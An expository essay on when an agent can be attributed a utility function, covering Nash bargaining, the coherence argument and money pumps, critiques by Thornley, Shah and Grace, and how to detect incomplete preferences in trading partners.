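# Attributing Utility Functions to Other Agents, and Trading with Agents That May Not Have Them

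## What a utility function is and what a trading partner would do with one

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The agent can be anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. Economists use utility functions to model buyers and sellers, and philosophers use them to explain what it means to choose rationally.

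Much of the theory of cooperation starts with two agents who each have a utility function and know the other's. We can then use bargaining theory to pick out a deal for them. But someone who meets an unfamiliar partner has to decide what to offer after seeing only some behaviour and perhaps hearing some claims. She needs to know when she can reasonably assume that her partner has a utility function she could learn, and what the two of them can trade if she can't assume this.

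### From preferences to numbers

An agent who prefers tea to coffee considers tea the more desirable of the two. If the agent can rank every option on a finite list, allowing ties, and the ranking never loops back on itself, then we can assign each option a number, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for ties. These numbers form an ordinal utility function, which represents only the order of the options. For three options, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking as 1, 50 and 51.

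Knowing how an agent ranks options isn't enough to tell which gamble it would prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even gamble between options with utilities 2 and 4 to an even gamble between options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only rank the options, we can replace the 5 with 10 and still describe the same agent. The second gamble then averages 5 and looks better.

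The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by using gambles to measure strength of preference. Take a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, and

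u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The sum in the middle is the lottery's expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities. Numbers that measure distance in this way form a cardinal utility function. Such a function exists for any agent whose preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions, and that agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

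The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have been at 4, and the new function would be u′ = 4u + 1. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b, for any b and any positive a. We can choose the zero and the unit freely, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature, but the relative size of the gaps stays the same. Under both u and u′, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

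Because of this freedom, the benefits of a trade to each party can't simply be added up. Two travellers could give identical answers to every question about lotteries even if, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, one finds the options anything from living hell to a dream come true and the other finds them all between bad and quite bad. Their utility functions would be the same, so without some further assumption it is meaningless to say that a deal gives one party more utility than it gives the other.

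### Fitting the behaviour and explaining it

People who attribute a utility function to an agent may mean only that some utility function fits the agent's behaviour. They may also be making the stronger claim that something in the agent plays the role of a utility function and helps produce that behaviour.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, name the two attitudes behind these claims. A behaviourist treats preferences and beliefs as only a way of redescribing what people do or are disposed to do, while a mentalist treats them as real phenomena. The choice between the two affects even basic conditions such as completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness holds automatically if preferring is just choosing and the agent has to choose something, but if preferring is a judgment about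 what is better, the agent may have no judgment about some options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgment of this kind, which explains choices and is distinct from them.

Even a perfect fit doesn't establish the stronger claim. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, rational agents need only act as if they maximized expected utility; they need not calculate it or even have the concept. A second problem is that whenever an agent's preferences fit maximizing expected utility with ordinary probabilities, they also fit maximizing some other quantity with degrees of belief that are not probabilities. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses this point, which is due to Lyle Zynda. Anyone who believes the stronger claim has to decide whether these are two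 different psychologies or two notations for one, and the agent's choices alone can't answer that.

A utility function fitted to past sales is all a trading partner needs to repeat a purchase on familiar terms, but when the offer is new, the partner also needs to know something about what produces the behaviour. Suppose a vending machine and a kiosk keeper both sell the same chocolate bar for two dollars and refuse one dollar. A single utility function, which ranks two dollars above the bar and the bar above one dollar, fits every sale either has made. But if a customer offers a worthless metal disc with the weight and size of the right coin, the machine releases the bar and the keeper doesn't.

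### Consistent, legible and stable preferences

A trading partner might also want more from an agent than a utility function. Preferences are consistent if a single utility function can represent them, legible if another agent can learn them accurately enough to act on them, and stable if they stay the same over time and across ways of presenting the same choice. People often treat these properties as one thing, "knowing what someone wants", but preferences frequently have some of them without the others.

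An antiques dealer with firm tastes and a good poker face has consistent, stable preferences that a customer can't read. A man shopping for the week has consistent preferences at any given moment and will tell anyone what they are, but he wants pastries before lunch and salad after. A colleague has for years picked tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. Her preferences are stable, and legible enough that the whole office can predict her choice from any pair, but no utility function represents them, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than juice, and juice a higher number than tea.

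Someone can do business with the colleague. Whoever brings the drinks only needs to know what she'll take from today's tray, which is much less than a utility function.

### What a simple trade requires

A reservation price is the worst price at which a party would still trade. Market Subwiki's *Reservation price* defines a buyer's as the most she would pay; a seller's is the least he would accept. Suppose a woman would pay up to $120 for a used bicycle and its owner would sell it for $80 or more. If they agree on $95, she is $25 better off than without the trade and he is $15 better off. Their combined benefit, called the gains from trade, is $40. Any other price between $80 and $120 would divide the same $40 differently.

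At $95 the sale is a Pareto improvement on no sale, meaning it makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. The disagreement point is the situation they fall back on if talks fail. Here, he keeps the bicycle and she keeps her money, but alternatives elsewhere can change that. 1cademy's *Motivation for Voluntary Economic Interaction* gives the textbook view that voluntary exchange has to beat each party's next best option. If a shop down the road sells an equally good bicycle for $100, the woman's reservation price drops from $120 to $100, and the gains from trade drop to $20.

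None of this required a full utility function. Each party needed one number of their own, and neither would have needed the other's if the owner had put a $95 price tag on the bicycle. But money made this much easier by giving the two a common measure, which let us add $25 to $15, and by letting them divide the gains as finely as they liked. Without money, someone who wants to single out one deal as the reasonable one has to know far more.

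### The Nash bargaining solution

In the standard treatment, *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) considered two parties who can cooperate in more than one way and looked for the deal each could rationally expect.

Suppose Ana and Ben have joint use of a cottage for one summer, and neither may use it without the other's consent. In outcome P, Ana has it for the whole summer. In Q, Ben does. In R they take half the summer each. If they can't agree, the cottage stands empty. Write Ana's utility first and Ben's second:

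P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1), R = (0.6, 0.6), disagreement = (0, 0).

They may also agree to a lottery, such as tossing a coin for the whole summer. Nash's solution is the available deal, lotteries included, with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. Because the disagreement point is zero for both, their gains equal their utilities. To test whether the solution depends on the scale, we can measure Ben's utility in a unit one tenth the size, which multiplies all his numbers by ten.

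| Deal | Ana | Ben | Product | Ben, new unit | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin toss between P and Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 6 | 3.6 |

R has the highest product in both units, and no lottery that mixes R with P or Q has a higher one. Changing the unit multiplies every product by the same factor, so their order can't change. If we added utilities instead, the choice would depend on the unit. In the old unit the sums are 1 for P, 1 for Q and 1.2 for R, so R wins. In the new unit they are 1, 10 and 6.6, so Q wins and Ben gets the cottage for the summer, even though only the unit of his utility has changed. Shifting the zero doesn't change the product rule's choice either, as long as we subtract the disagreement utility before multiplying.

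Why the product, of all things? Nash derived it from four conditions, which Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, restates in a tidier form:

- Changing the unit of either party's utility does not change the deal.
- Striking out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal.
- If the situation is symmetric between the parties, they gain equally.
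- No other available deal is better for both.

To prove this, we can choose units so that the deal with the largest product sits at (1, 1), which the first condition permits. No available deal then has utilities summing to more than 2, so all of them fit inside a larger, symmetric set of imaginary deals with (1, 1) on its edge. In that larger set, the third and fourth conditions leave (1, 1) as the only possible solution. By the second condition, removing the imaginary deals doesn't change the solution. Roth also showed that the same solution follows if the fourth condition is replaced by the requirement that both parties end up better off than at the disagreement point.

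The conditions are reasonable but not compulsory. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from a different set of four conditions and derived a different unique answer. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the cottage case, the two rules agree on R. If R were worth 0.8 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben, Nash's rule would still select it, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would select a lottery with roughly a 23% chance of Q and R otherwise, which is worth about 0.62 to each of them. Two agents with perfect knowledge of each other's utilities could therefore still disagree about which rule to use.

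### What the calculation had to know

Nash was open about his idealizations. He assumed that the bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". For the cottage, that knowledge comes to this:

- which deals are possible, lotteries included;
- how each party ranks them;
- how strongly each party prefers one to another (Ana's 0.6 means that she would be indifferent between sharing and a 60% chance of the whole summer, with nothing otherwise);
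- what failing to agree is worth to each party, on that party's own scale.

It needed everything on the list, though not a common unit for Ana and Ben, and fairly small errors change the result. Suppose half a summer is worth only 0.2 to Ana. Her ranking stays the same, but the product at R falls to 0.12 and the coin toss becomes the solution. Or suppose Ben has a friend with a spare room by the sea, so failing to agree is worth 0.5 to him. The solution then becomes a lottery with a 62.5% chance of R and a 37.5% chance of Q, which raises Ben from 0.6 to 0.75 and lowers Ana to 0.375. Ana can't work this out unless she knows about the friend.

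The information needed to work out a trade grows quickly with the number of things at stake. In an example of Nash's, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale. To reach that answer, Nash wrote down eighteen utilities and had to assume that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts.

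### A dispute about known utility functions

Two users of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued about whether one agent could ever know another this well, in a thread that began with threats and bargaining power. One, mako yass, thought that advanced agents could be built to prove to one another what they believe. The other, Dagon, doubted that two agents of similar ability could ever be transparent to each other.

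In reply, mako yass argued that trust doesn't require a full simulation of the other mind. For example, someone who knows how DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go, can be sure that it will never take a bribe to lose a match, even if they know nothing about its internal weights. The broader claim was that if we know an agent's utility function and know that its design is robust, we know what it will do. Dagon answered that we have "zero examples of robust-designed agents with known utility functions", so nobody can say whether such agents will become the norm.

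Neither defines "robust". The Alignment Forum's *Robust Agents* page uses the term for decision-makers with a coherent set of values and decision procedures, who can therefore cope with new circumstances. On that definition, the general claim depends on the stronger of the two claims about utility functions, because a function that merely fits past behaviour, like the vending machine's, may not predict the response to the next offer.

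The AlphaZero example is weaker than it looks. We don't need a utility function to see that the program can't take a bribe, because its only outputs are moves and evaluations in a board game. Knowing that it plays to win also doesn't let a much weaker player predict its next move. Even if we knew an agent's utility function, we would also need to know its beliefs and options to predict what it would do. For example, Ana may want the cottage exactly as much as the table shows but never raise the subject, because she thinks Ben will refuse.

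Still, Dagon's reply does not refute the general claim, which is conditional. Dagon denies only that anyone has met an agent to which it applies. This objection would matter less if any sufficiently capable agent had to end up with a utility function.

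## Whether an agent must have a utility function

The coherence argument is the best-known reason for expecting capable agents to have utility functions. Its starting point is that an agent without one may lose things it values and get nothing in return. A dominated strategy is a course of action worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In outline, the argument runs:

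1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we can represent sufficiently advanced agents as maximizing expected utility.

This version of the argument comes from a critic, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who published *There are no coherence theorems* in 2023 under the name EJT. He traces the argument to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who offered a version of expected utility theory "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, later compared the theorems to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure".

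Omohundro and Yudkowsky wanted to predict how advanced AI systems would behave, but the argument does not depend on the agent being a machine. If the argument is sound, someone who meets a capable, unfamiliar agent can assume that some utility function fits it, and only has to find out which one.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Preferences over lotteries must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to fit a utility function. X ≽ Y means that the agent considers X at least as good as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. All probabilities in the table lie strictly between 0 and 1.

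| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers. | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p |
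| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some mixture is worse. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q |

The traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. By independence, she must prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to one between Bangkok and Amsterdam, because the two gambles differ only in what she gets if the coin lands heads. She would violate continuity if she dreaded Amsterdam so much that she always chose a certain trip to Bangkok over a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, however small the chance of Amsterdam.

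If an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ X(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ Y(ω)u(ω).

Here X(ω) is the probability that lottery X yields outcome ω, and each sum runs over all outcomes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the theorem in this form for a finite set of outcomes. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks even one axiom has no such function. But the theorem does not imply that such an agent loses anything. We can use it to work out what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, but not to show that any agent will.

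### Savage, Dutch books and the complete class theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, which suits a lottery with printed odds. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to recover both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences between bets, which covers cases like a horse race, where people disagree about the odds. He too began with axioms, including completeness and transitivity, and neither theorem involves dominated strategies.

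A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose a man is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. He considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.20, and he loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. An agent is open to bets like these if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A companion result covers agents that revise their beliefs in the wrong way when they learn something. Both results constrain only beliefs, so an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability could still have circular preferences among drinks.

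The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument requires. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation, such as taking an umbrella whenever the barometer falls. One policy strictly dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. However, the proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so we can't use it to show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid dominated policies.

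### A money pump against circular preferences

The usual way to connect preferences with losses is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The colleague described earlier picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. Suppose she would pay 10 cents to swap any of these drinks for one she prefers. She is holding a cup of tea when a trader makes her three offers.

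| Trade | She gives | She gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea and 10 cents | juice | 10 cents |
| 2 | juice and 10 cents | coffee | 20 cents |
| 3 | coffee and 10 cents | tea | 30 cents |

She has her tea again but is 30 cents poorer, and the trader can start again. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), only the last trade costs her anything, which is enough to produce a loss.

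Whether the trader's plan works depends on what she can foresee. If she knows all three offers in advance, and knows that he will leave as soon as she refuses one, she can reason backwards. Once she had coffee, she would pay for tea. So trading her juice for coffee would leave her with tea, which she likes less than juice, and she would have paid another 20 cents. She therefore keeps the juice. She has not been money-pumped, because she has paid only 10 cents and has a drink she prefers to the one she started with.

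Foresight doesn't protect her from every trader, though. Suppose another trader explains his whole plan while she still has her tea. He will leave right away if she pays him 10 cents. If she doesn't pay, he will offer a free swap of her tea for coffee, and leave if she accepts. If she declines, he will offer a free swap of her tea for juice, then leave whether or not she accepts.

She knows she would accept the juice, since she prefers it to tea. If she turned down the coffee, she would therefore end up with juice, and she prefers coffee to juice, so she would accept the coffee. So if she refuses to pay now, she will end up with coffee. She prefers tea to coffee by more than 10 cents, so she pays, even though she could have kept her tea for free by refusing to pay and then turning down both the coffee and the juice.

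This pump works because the colleague considers only what lies ahead each time she decides. If she could resolve at the start to refuse every trade, and stick to it, she would keep her 10 cents. A commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that even an agent with circular preferences can always escape a pump by refusing whichever trade would complete it. Gustafsson has a chapter arguing against this kind of resolute choice, which does have a drawback. To keep her resolution, the colleague would have to turn down free juice while holding tea, even though she prefers the juice.

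Both traders must also know her tastes and control which offers she gets and in what order. In an office where drinks arrive on a tray and nobody charges for swaps, she may never lose money because of her circular preferences.

### Thornley's objection and the replies

Thornley objects that the coherence argument needs a theorem that none of its advocates has produced. The theorems they cite either leave out losses, constrain only beliefs, or assume completeness and transitivity. Money pumps don't establish a theorem either, because they depend on assumptions about foresight, resolve and the available trades that may be false. He also thinks the missing theorem would be false, because an agent that leaves some options unranked can avoid dominated strategies by keeping track of what it has turned down. Thornley says that Omohundro, in his derivation, overlooks completeness and continuity and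 confuses having no cycles with being transitive.

Much of the discussion under the post was about what counts as a "coherence theorem". One commenter called the title plainly wrong, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern result is a theorem about agents that are coherent in some sense. The commenter argued that by Thornley's standard, one could also deny that there are voting impossibility theorems just because their assumptions don't always hold. Others preferred a looser definition, which counts any result of the form "be consistent in way X or suffer penalty Y". Levine still called the von Neumann–Morgenstern result a coherence theorem in 2026.

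Thornley was happy to let people use the term "coherence theorem" as they liked. He replied that no cited theorem qualifies under a narrow definition, and that the theorems that qualify under a broad one don't support the argument. He is right, because calling the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a coherence theorem doesn't add any claim about losses to it.

One commenter tried to supply the missing argument that preferences must be transitive and complete, which would let the complete class theorem apply. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a penny for each trade around the circle. If the agent has no preference between two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump. Thornley replied that the swaps fail against an agent that remembers its earlier options, and that the penny trades rule out only circular preferences,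 whereas transitivity requires more.

Mongin had made the same point about circles in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012). Someone might prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice, but be indifferent between tea and juice. Her preferences don't form a circle, but they aren't transitive either. Another commenter found a money pump for this case. The drinker starts with juice, then pays 10 cents to swap it for coffee and another 10 cents to swap the coffee for tea. Since she is indifferent between tea and juice, she then accepts 1 cent to swap back to juice, which leaves her 19 cents poorer than when she started. Thornley accepted that such a pump works against indifference, but said that it wouldn't work against someone who can't rank tea against juice.

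He had assumed that the agent knows in advance what trades it will face. That is reasonable if the question is whether its preferences are irrational, but in the same exchange he said he had become less convinced that it is a good assumption for predicting what advanced artificial agents will do. Without it, he wrote, there may after all be reason to expect them to have transitive preferences. This concession matters for trade because people who trade rarely know the whole sequence of offers to come.

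Other commenters doubted that anyone had held the view Thornley was attacking. An extremely capable agent might satisfy the axioms everywhere except on one trivial matter that never comes up. Strictly speaking, it would have no utility function, but this would make no practical difference. Thornley answered that he was disputing a weaker claim, that there is at least one situation in which such an agent would follow a dominated strategy. Both sides can be right. A trading partner can use an approximate utility function, but needs some reason to think that the exceptions will never come up.

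### Gustafsson's defence of the axioms

Gustafsson's book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. He finds the ones for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, and makes a weaker case for continuity. He considers only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, which isn't a serious restriction for most trades.

The four arguments aren't independent. Thornley points to a footnote in which Gustafsson says that his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. At each step of a pump, the trader needs the agent either to prefer the new offer or to treat the two options as equal, in which case a small bonus will make it trade. If the agent can't rank the options, the bonus may not be enough. Gustafsson's defence of the other three axioms therefore depends on completeness, and Thornley thinks an agent can escape the pump for completeness.

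A trading partner deciding what to offer needs to predict what the agent will do. Gustafsson argues that the axioms are requirements of rationality, but an agent may not meet those requirements. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers the same kind of defence, on the ground that agents who violate the axioms will make patently bad choices in certain problems with several stages.

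Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. This premise may be right as a norm, but as a prediction it is wrong about anyone who lets the memory of an earlier offer influence the next choice, as hagglers do.

The closest thing to the missing theorem may be a result by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. According to *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, he showed that an agent is immune to a generalized form of money pump if and only if it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms other than continuity. This doesn't quite give the agent a utility function, which requires continuity as well. It also leaves open whether real agents face these generalized trades, or choose in the way the pump requires.

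### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, approached the coherence argument from the other side. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he grants that a very capable agent will look to us like an expected utility maximizer, but points out that so will everything else. Let h be the entire history of the world up to some moment and a an action the agent could take next. Define

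U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function U can assign 1 to whatever the agent does at each step and less to any other behaviour. The agent then maximizes U. This works for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A.

No utility function over drinks represents the colleague's circular tastes, but a function over histories can, because it can give tea one number when the alternative was coffee and another when it was juice. The money pump also doesn't have to count as a loss, since she may have wanted to make those three swaps and pay for them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped the traveler if they wanted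 to spend time in Paris.

A function like Shah's is useless in trade because it can't be used to predict what an agent will do. Suppose a stallholder sold a lamp for $20 on Monday, refused $30 for an identical lamp on Tuesday and gave one away on Wednesday. A customer wants to know if $25 will buy one on Thursday. Two functions over histories fit his record perfectly, since both give 1 to all his past actions, but one gives 1 to accepting her $25 and the other gives 1 to refusing it. To choose between them, she would already have to know what he will do, which is what she wanted to predict.

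A function over lamps and dollars, by contrast, can inform her, but only because it rules out some behaviour. If it assigns a higher number to $25 for a lamp than to keeping the lamp, he will accept $25 on Thursday and on any other day when his situation is the same. Such a function might not fit him, and on this record it probably doesn't, unless something changed between the sales.

Anyone using the coherence argument therefore has to specify what the agent's preferences are about. If they can be about whole histories, the conclusion is true of every agent, so a trading partner learns nothing from it. The conclusion would be useful if the preferences were about drinks, lamps and money, but then we need some evidence that the agent cares about those things and not about the day of the week or the order of the trades.

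Shah was concerned about AI risk and wanted to show that intelligence alone doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense. He would still usually expect goal-directed behaviour from a system that explicitly computes a utility function, since the function would have to be fairly simple. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that his reasoning is technically sound, but argues that it misses a connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals.

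### Pressure towards coherence

Grace argues that Shah concludes too much from his construction. Every behaviour is compatible with maximizing some utility function, but that doesn't make all behaviours equally likely. An agent can also look coherent from outside without being coherent, because coherence depends partly on the preferences and beliefs that produce its behaviour.

She imagines a software shopping assistant that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and finally a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership with a restriction that the $5 one didn't have. An observer could say that the assistant just enjoys agreeing to things. But if it actually prefers having a membership, having a better one and saving money, and weighs these preferences differently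 in different comparisons, it is defeating its own aims and has a reason to change.

To make sense of the preferences behind behaviour, Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or to the sea. Both cars are still for now, but the second is likely to drive off once the argument is over.

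Grace lists several ways inconsistency can lead an agent's preferences to change. The agent may notice its losses and revise its preferences. Its designers may correct it, or a process that selects for success may favour more coherent versions. More coherent agents may also have a competitive advantage over less coherent ones. She expects the changes to be modest. For example, an agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of red and blue balls.

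Levine (2026) makes a similar argument. An agent with intransitive preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money. Competition may therefore select over time for agents that are "well modeled as maximizing an objective", whether or not anyone designed them that way. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, but that a trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal.

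Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace observes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. She also says it isn't obvious that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, or that the argument applies to something whose only preferences are tendencies to behave in certain ways. Levine's main reservation is about computation, since exact expected utility maximization can require an agent to evaluate an enormous number of possible futures. At some point, becoming more consistent will use more resources than it saves.

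*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a LessWrong post, relies more on evidence from living things. It argues that a single fixed utility function poorly describes humans, other animals and probably systems trained by deep learning, which seem to have many values that different situations bring out. A commenter replied that agents may still remove the conflicts they notice among the things they care about, without coming to maximize one function in every situation. This seems the most plausible reading of the pressure that Grace and Levine describe. That pressure can only work where inconsistency does some harm, and where someone notices it or the agents who lose by it drop out. A currency dealer who quotes circular exchange rates will find out within minutes, but the colleague may keep her circular preferences among drinks until she retires.

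Even when the pressure makes an agent's preferences consistent, it doesn't determine what they will be. Suppose the colleague gets tired of paying the trader and reverses one of her three preferences. If she reverses her preference for juice over tea, her favourite drink will be tea. If she reverses tea over coffee, it will be coffee, and if she reverses coffee over juice, it will be juice. Each of these rankings is consistent. The paper *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes ways to score how consistent a language model's beliefs and choices are, similarly acknowledges that a perfect score doesn't restrict which objective the model has.

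### Dealing with an unknown partner

Suppose a wine merchant gets an enquiry from an unknown buyer, which might be a person, a committee or a piece of software. If she learns that it has traded wine for years with its own money, she has some reason to think that its preferences among familiar wines, at familiar prices, are close to consistent. She shouldn't plan to profit by leading it through a circle of trades that returns it to its original wine with less money. Even if its preferences are circular now, it could notice its losses, or resolve to refuse the trade that completes the circle.

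She has much less reason to extend this to wines the buyer has never bought or kinds of contract it has never signed, because it could not have learned about those from its past losses. She also cannot infer from its consistency that it wants good wine at a low price, since a buyer that consistently picks the heaviest bottles satisfies the axioms as well as a connoisseur does. If she finds a formula that fits all its past orders, she should ask which orders the formula would have ruled out before she uses it to set a price.

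The seller should be more hesitant to assume completeness than any other axiom. The buyer may prefer one Burgundy to another without having a view on how either compares with a case of port. If she offers it a Burgundy and the port, it can still order one, but its order wouldn't show that it had ranked them.

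## Agents that leave some options unranked

A wine buyer who has no preference between a Burgundy and a case of port may be indifferent, which means that it considers each at least as good as the other. It may also have a preferential gap, which means that it considers neither at least as good as the other. If we write ∥ for a gap, then

X ~ Y means that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X;

X ∥ Y means that neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X.

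Completeness rules out gaps, so no single utility function can represent an agent that has even one.

### How to detect a gap

Thornley's test for whether an agent is indifferent between two options or leaves them unranked is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose a woman doesn't mind which of two pots she gets, each containing $10. If we add a dollar to the first pot, she will take that one. But suppose she can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, she may still be unable to choose, even though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

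The test relies on transitivity. If she prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, then she also prefers A+ to B. So if she prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A+ and B, she was not indifferent between A and B.

An agent that can't rank two options may just be bad at telling similar values apart. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) distinguishes this from a true gap in the agent's preferences. In its model of limited discernment, an agent has one utility function but can rank two options only if their utilities differ by more than a threshold σ. Such an agent might be unable to rank B against either A or A+, a noticeable improvement on A. But if A++ is a noticeable improvement on A+, its utility is more than 2σ above A's, so B can't be within σ of both A and A++. If an agent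 can't rank B against either of those two, a single utility function with a fixed threshold doesn't explain the gap.

Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, suggest identifying options a person can't compare by watching for whether she puts off choosing between them. Someone who prefers A to B has no reason to keep both available, so if she does, they infer that she can't compare them. But not everyone who can't compare two options will want to wait. In their example, a man on a first date can't decide whether a cheap bar or an expensive restaurant is better for dinner. He could postpone the decision by picking a cinema next door to both, but he might prefer settling on either place to worrying about dinner throughout the film.

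Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that aggregate choices can also be enough to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, if the data include a suitable instrumental variable (roughly, something that affects choices but is unrelated to tastes). In their model, each option has an upper and a lower utility, so a person may be unable to compare two options. They apply their methods to Ohio's 2018 midterm elections. A trader couldn't use a result like this to identify which of her customers have incomplete preferences.

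### What forced choices hide

Most records of choices don't include the answer "I can't compare these". Benavoli and colleagues show what happens when someone who can't compare the options has to choose anyway. Suppose the wine buyer is a restaurant that cares about how well a wine suits its food and how long an opened bottle keeps.

| Wine | Food | Keeping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgundy | 8 | 2 | 5 |
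| Better Burgundy | 8.5 | 2 | 5.25 |
| Port | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| House red | 7 | 1.5 | 4.25 |

Both Burgundies beat the house red on both counts, but neither beats the port on both. In the model, a buyer who has to choose gives food a weight w and keeping a weight 1 − w, then picks the wine with the higher weighted score. The weight varies from one order to the next around an average t. The buyer picks the Burgundy over the port whenever w is above 4/9, and the chance of this is roughly

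Φ( [5t − 4(1 − t)] / 9τ ).

Here 5 is the Burgundy's lead on food, 4 is its deficit on keeping, 9 is their sum, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If t is 1/2 and τ is 0.1, the buyer orders the Burgundy about 71% of the time. Replacing it with the better Burgundy raises that share to just under 80%.

The restaurant has made no mistakes, but someone who assumes that it has a single utility function will conclude that it slightly prefers the Burgundy and makes a mistake on 29% of its orders. One clue is that it never orders the house red when the Burgundy is available. If its orders were noisy, with the same amount of noise for every pair, it would pick the house red about one time in five. Noise that appears only where two criteria conflict is evidence that the agent leaves those options unranked.

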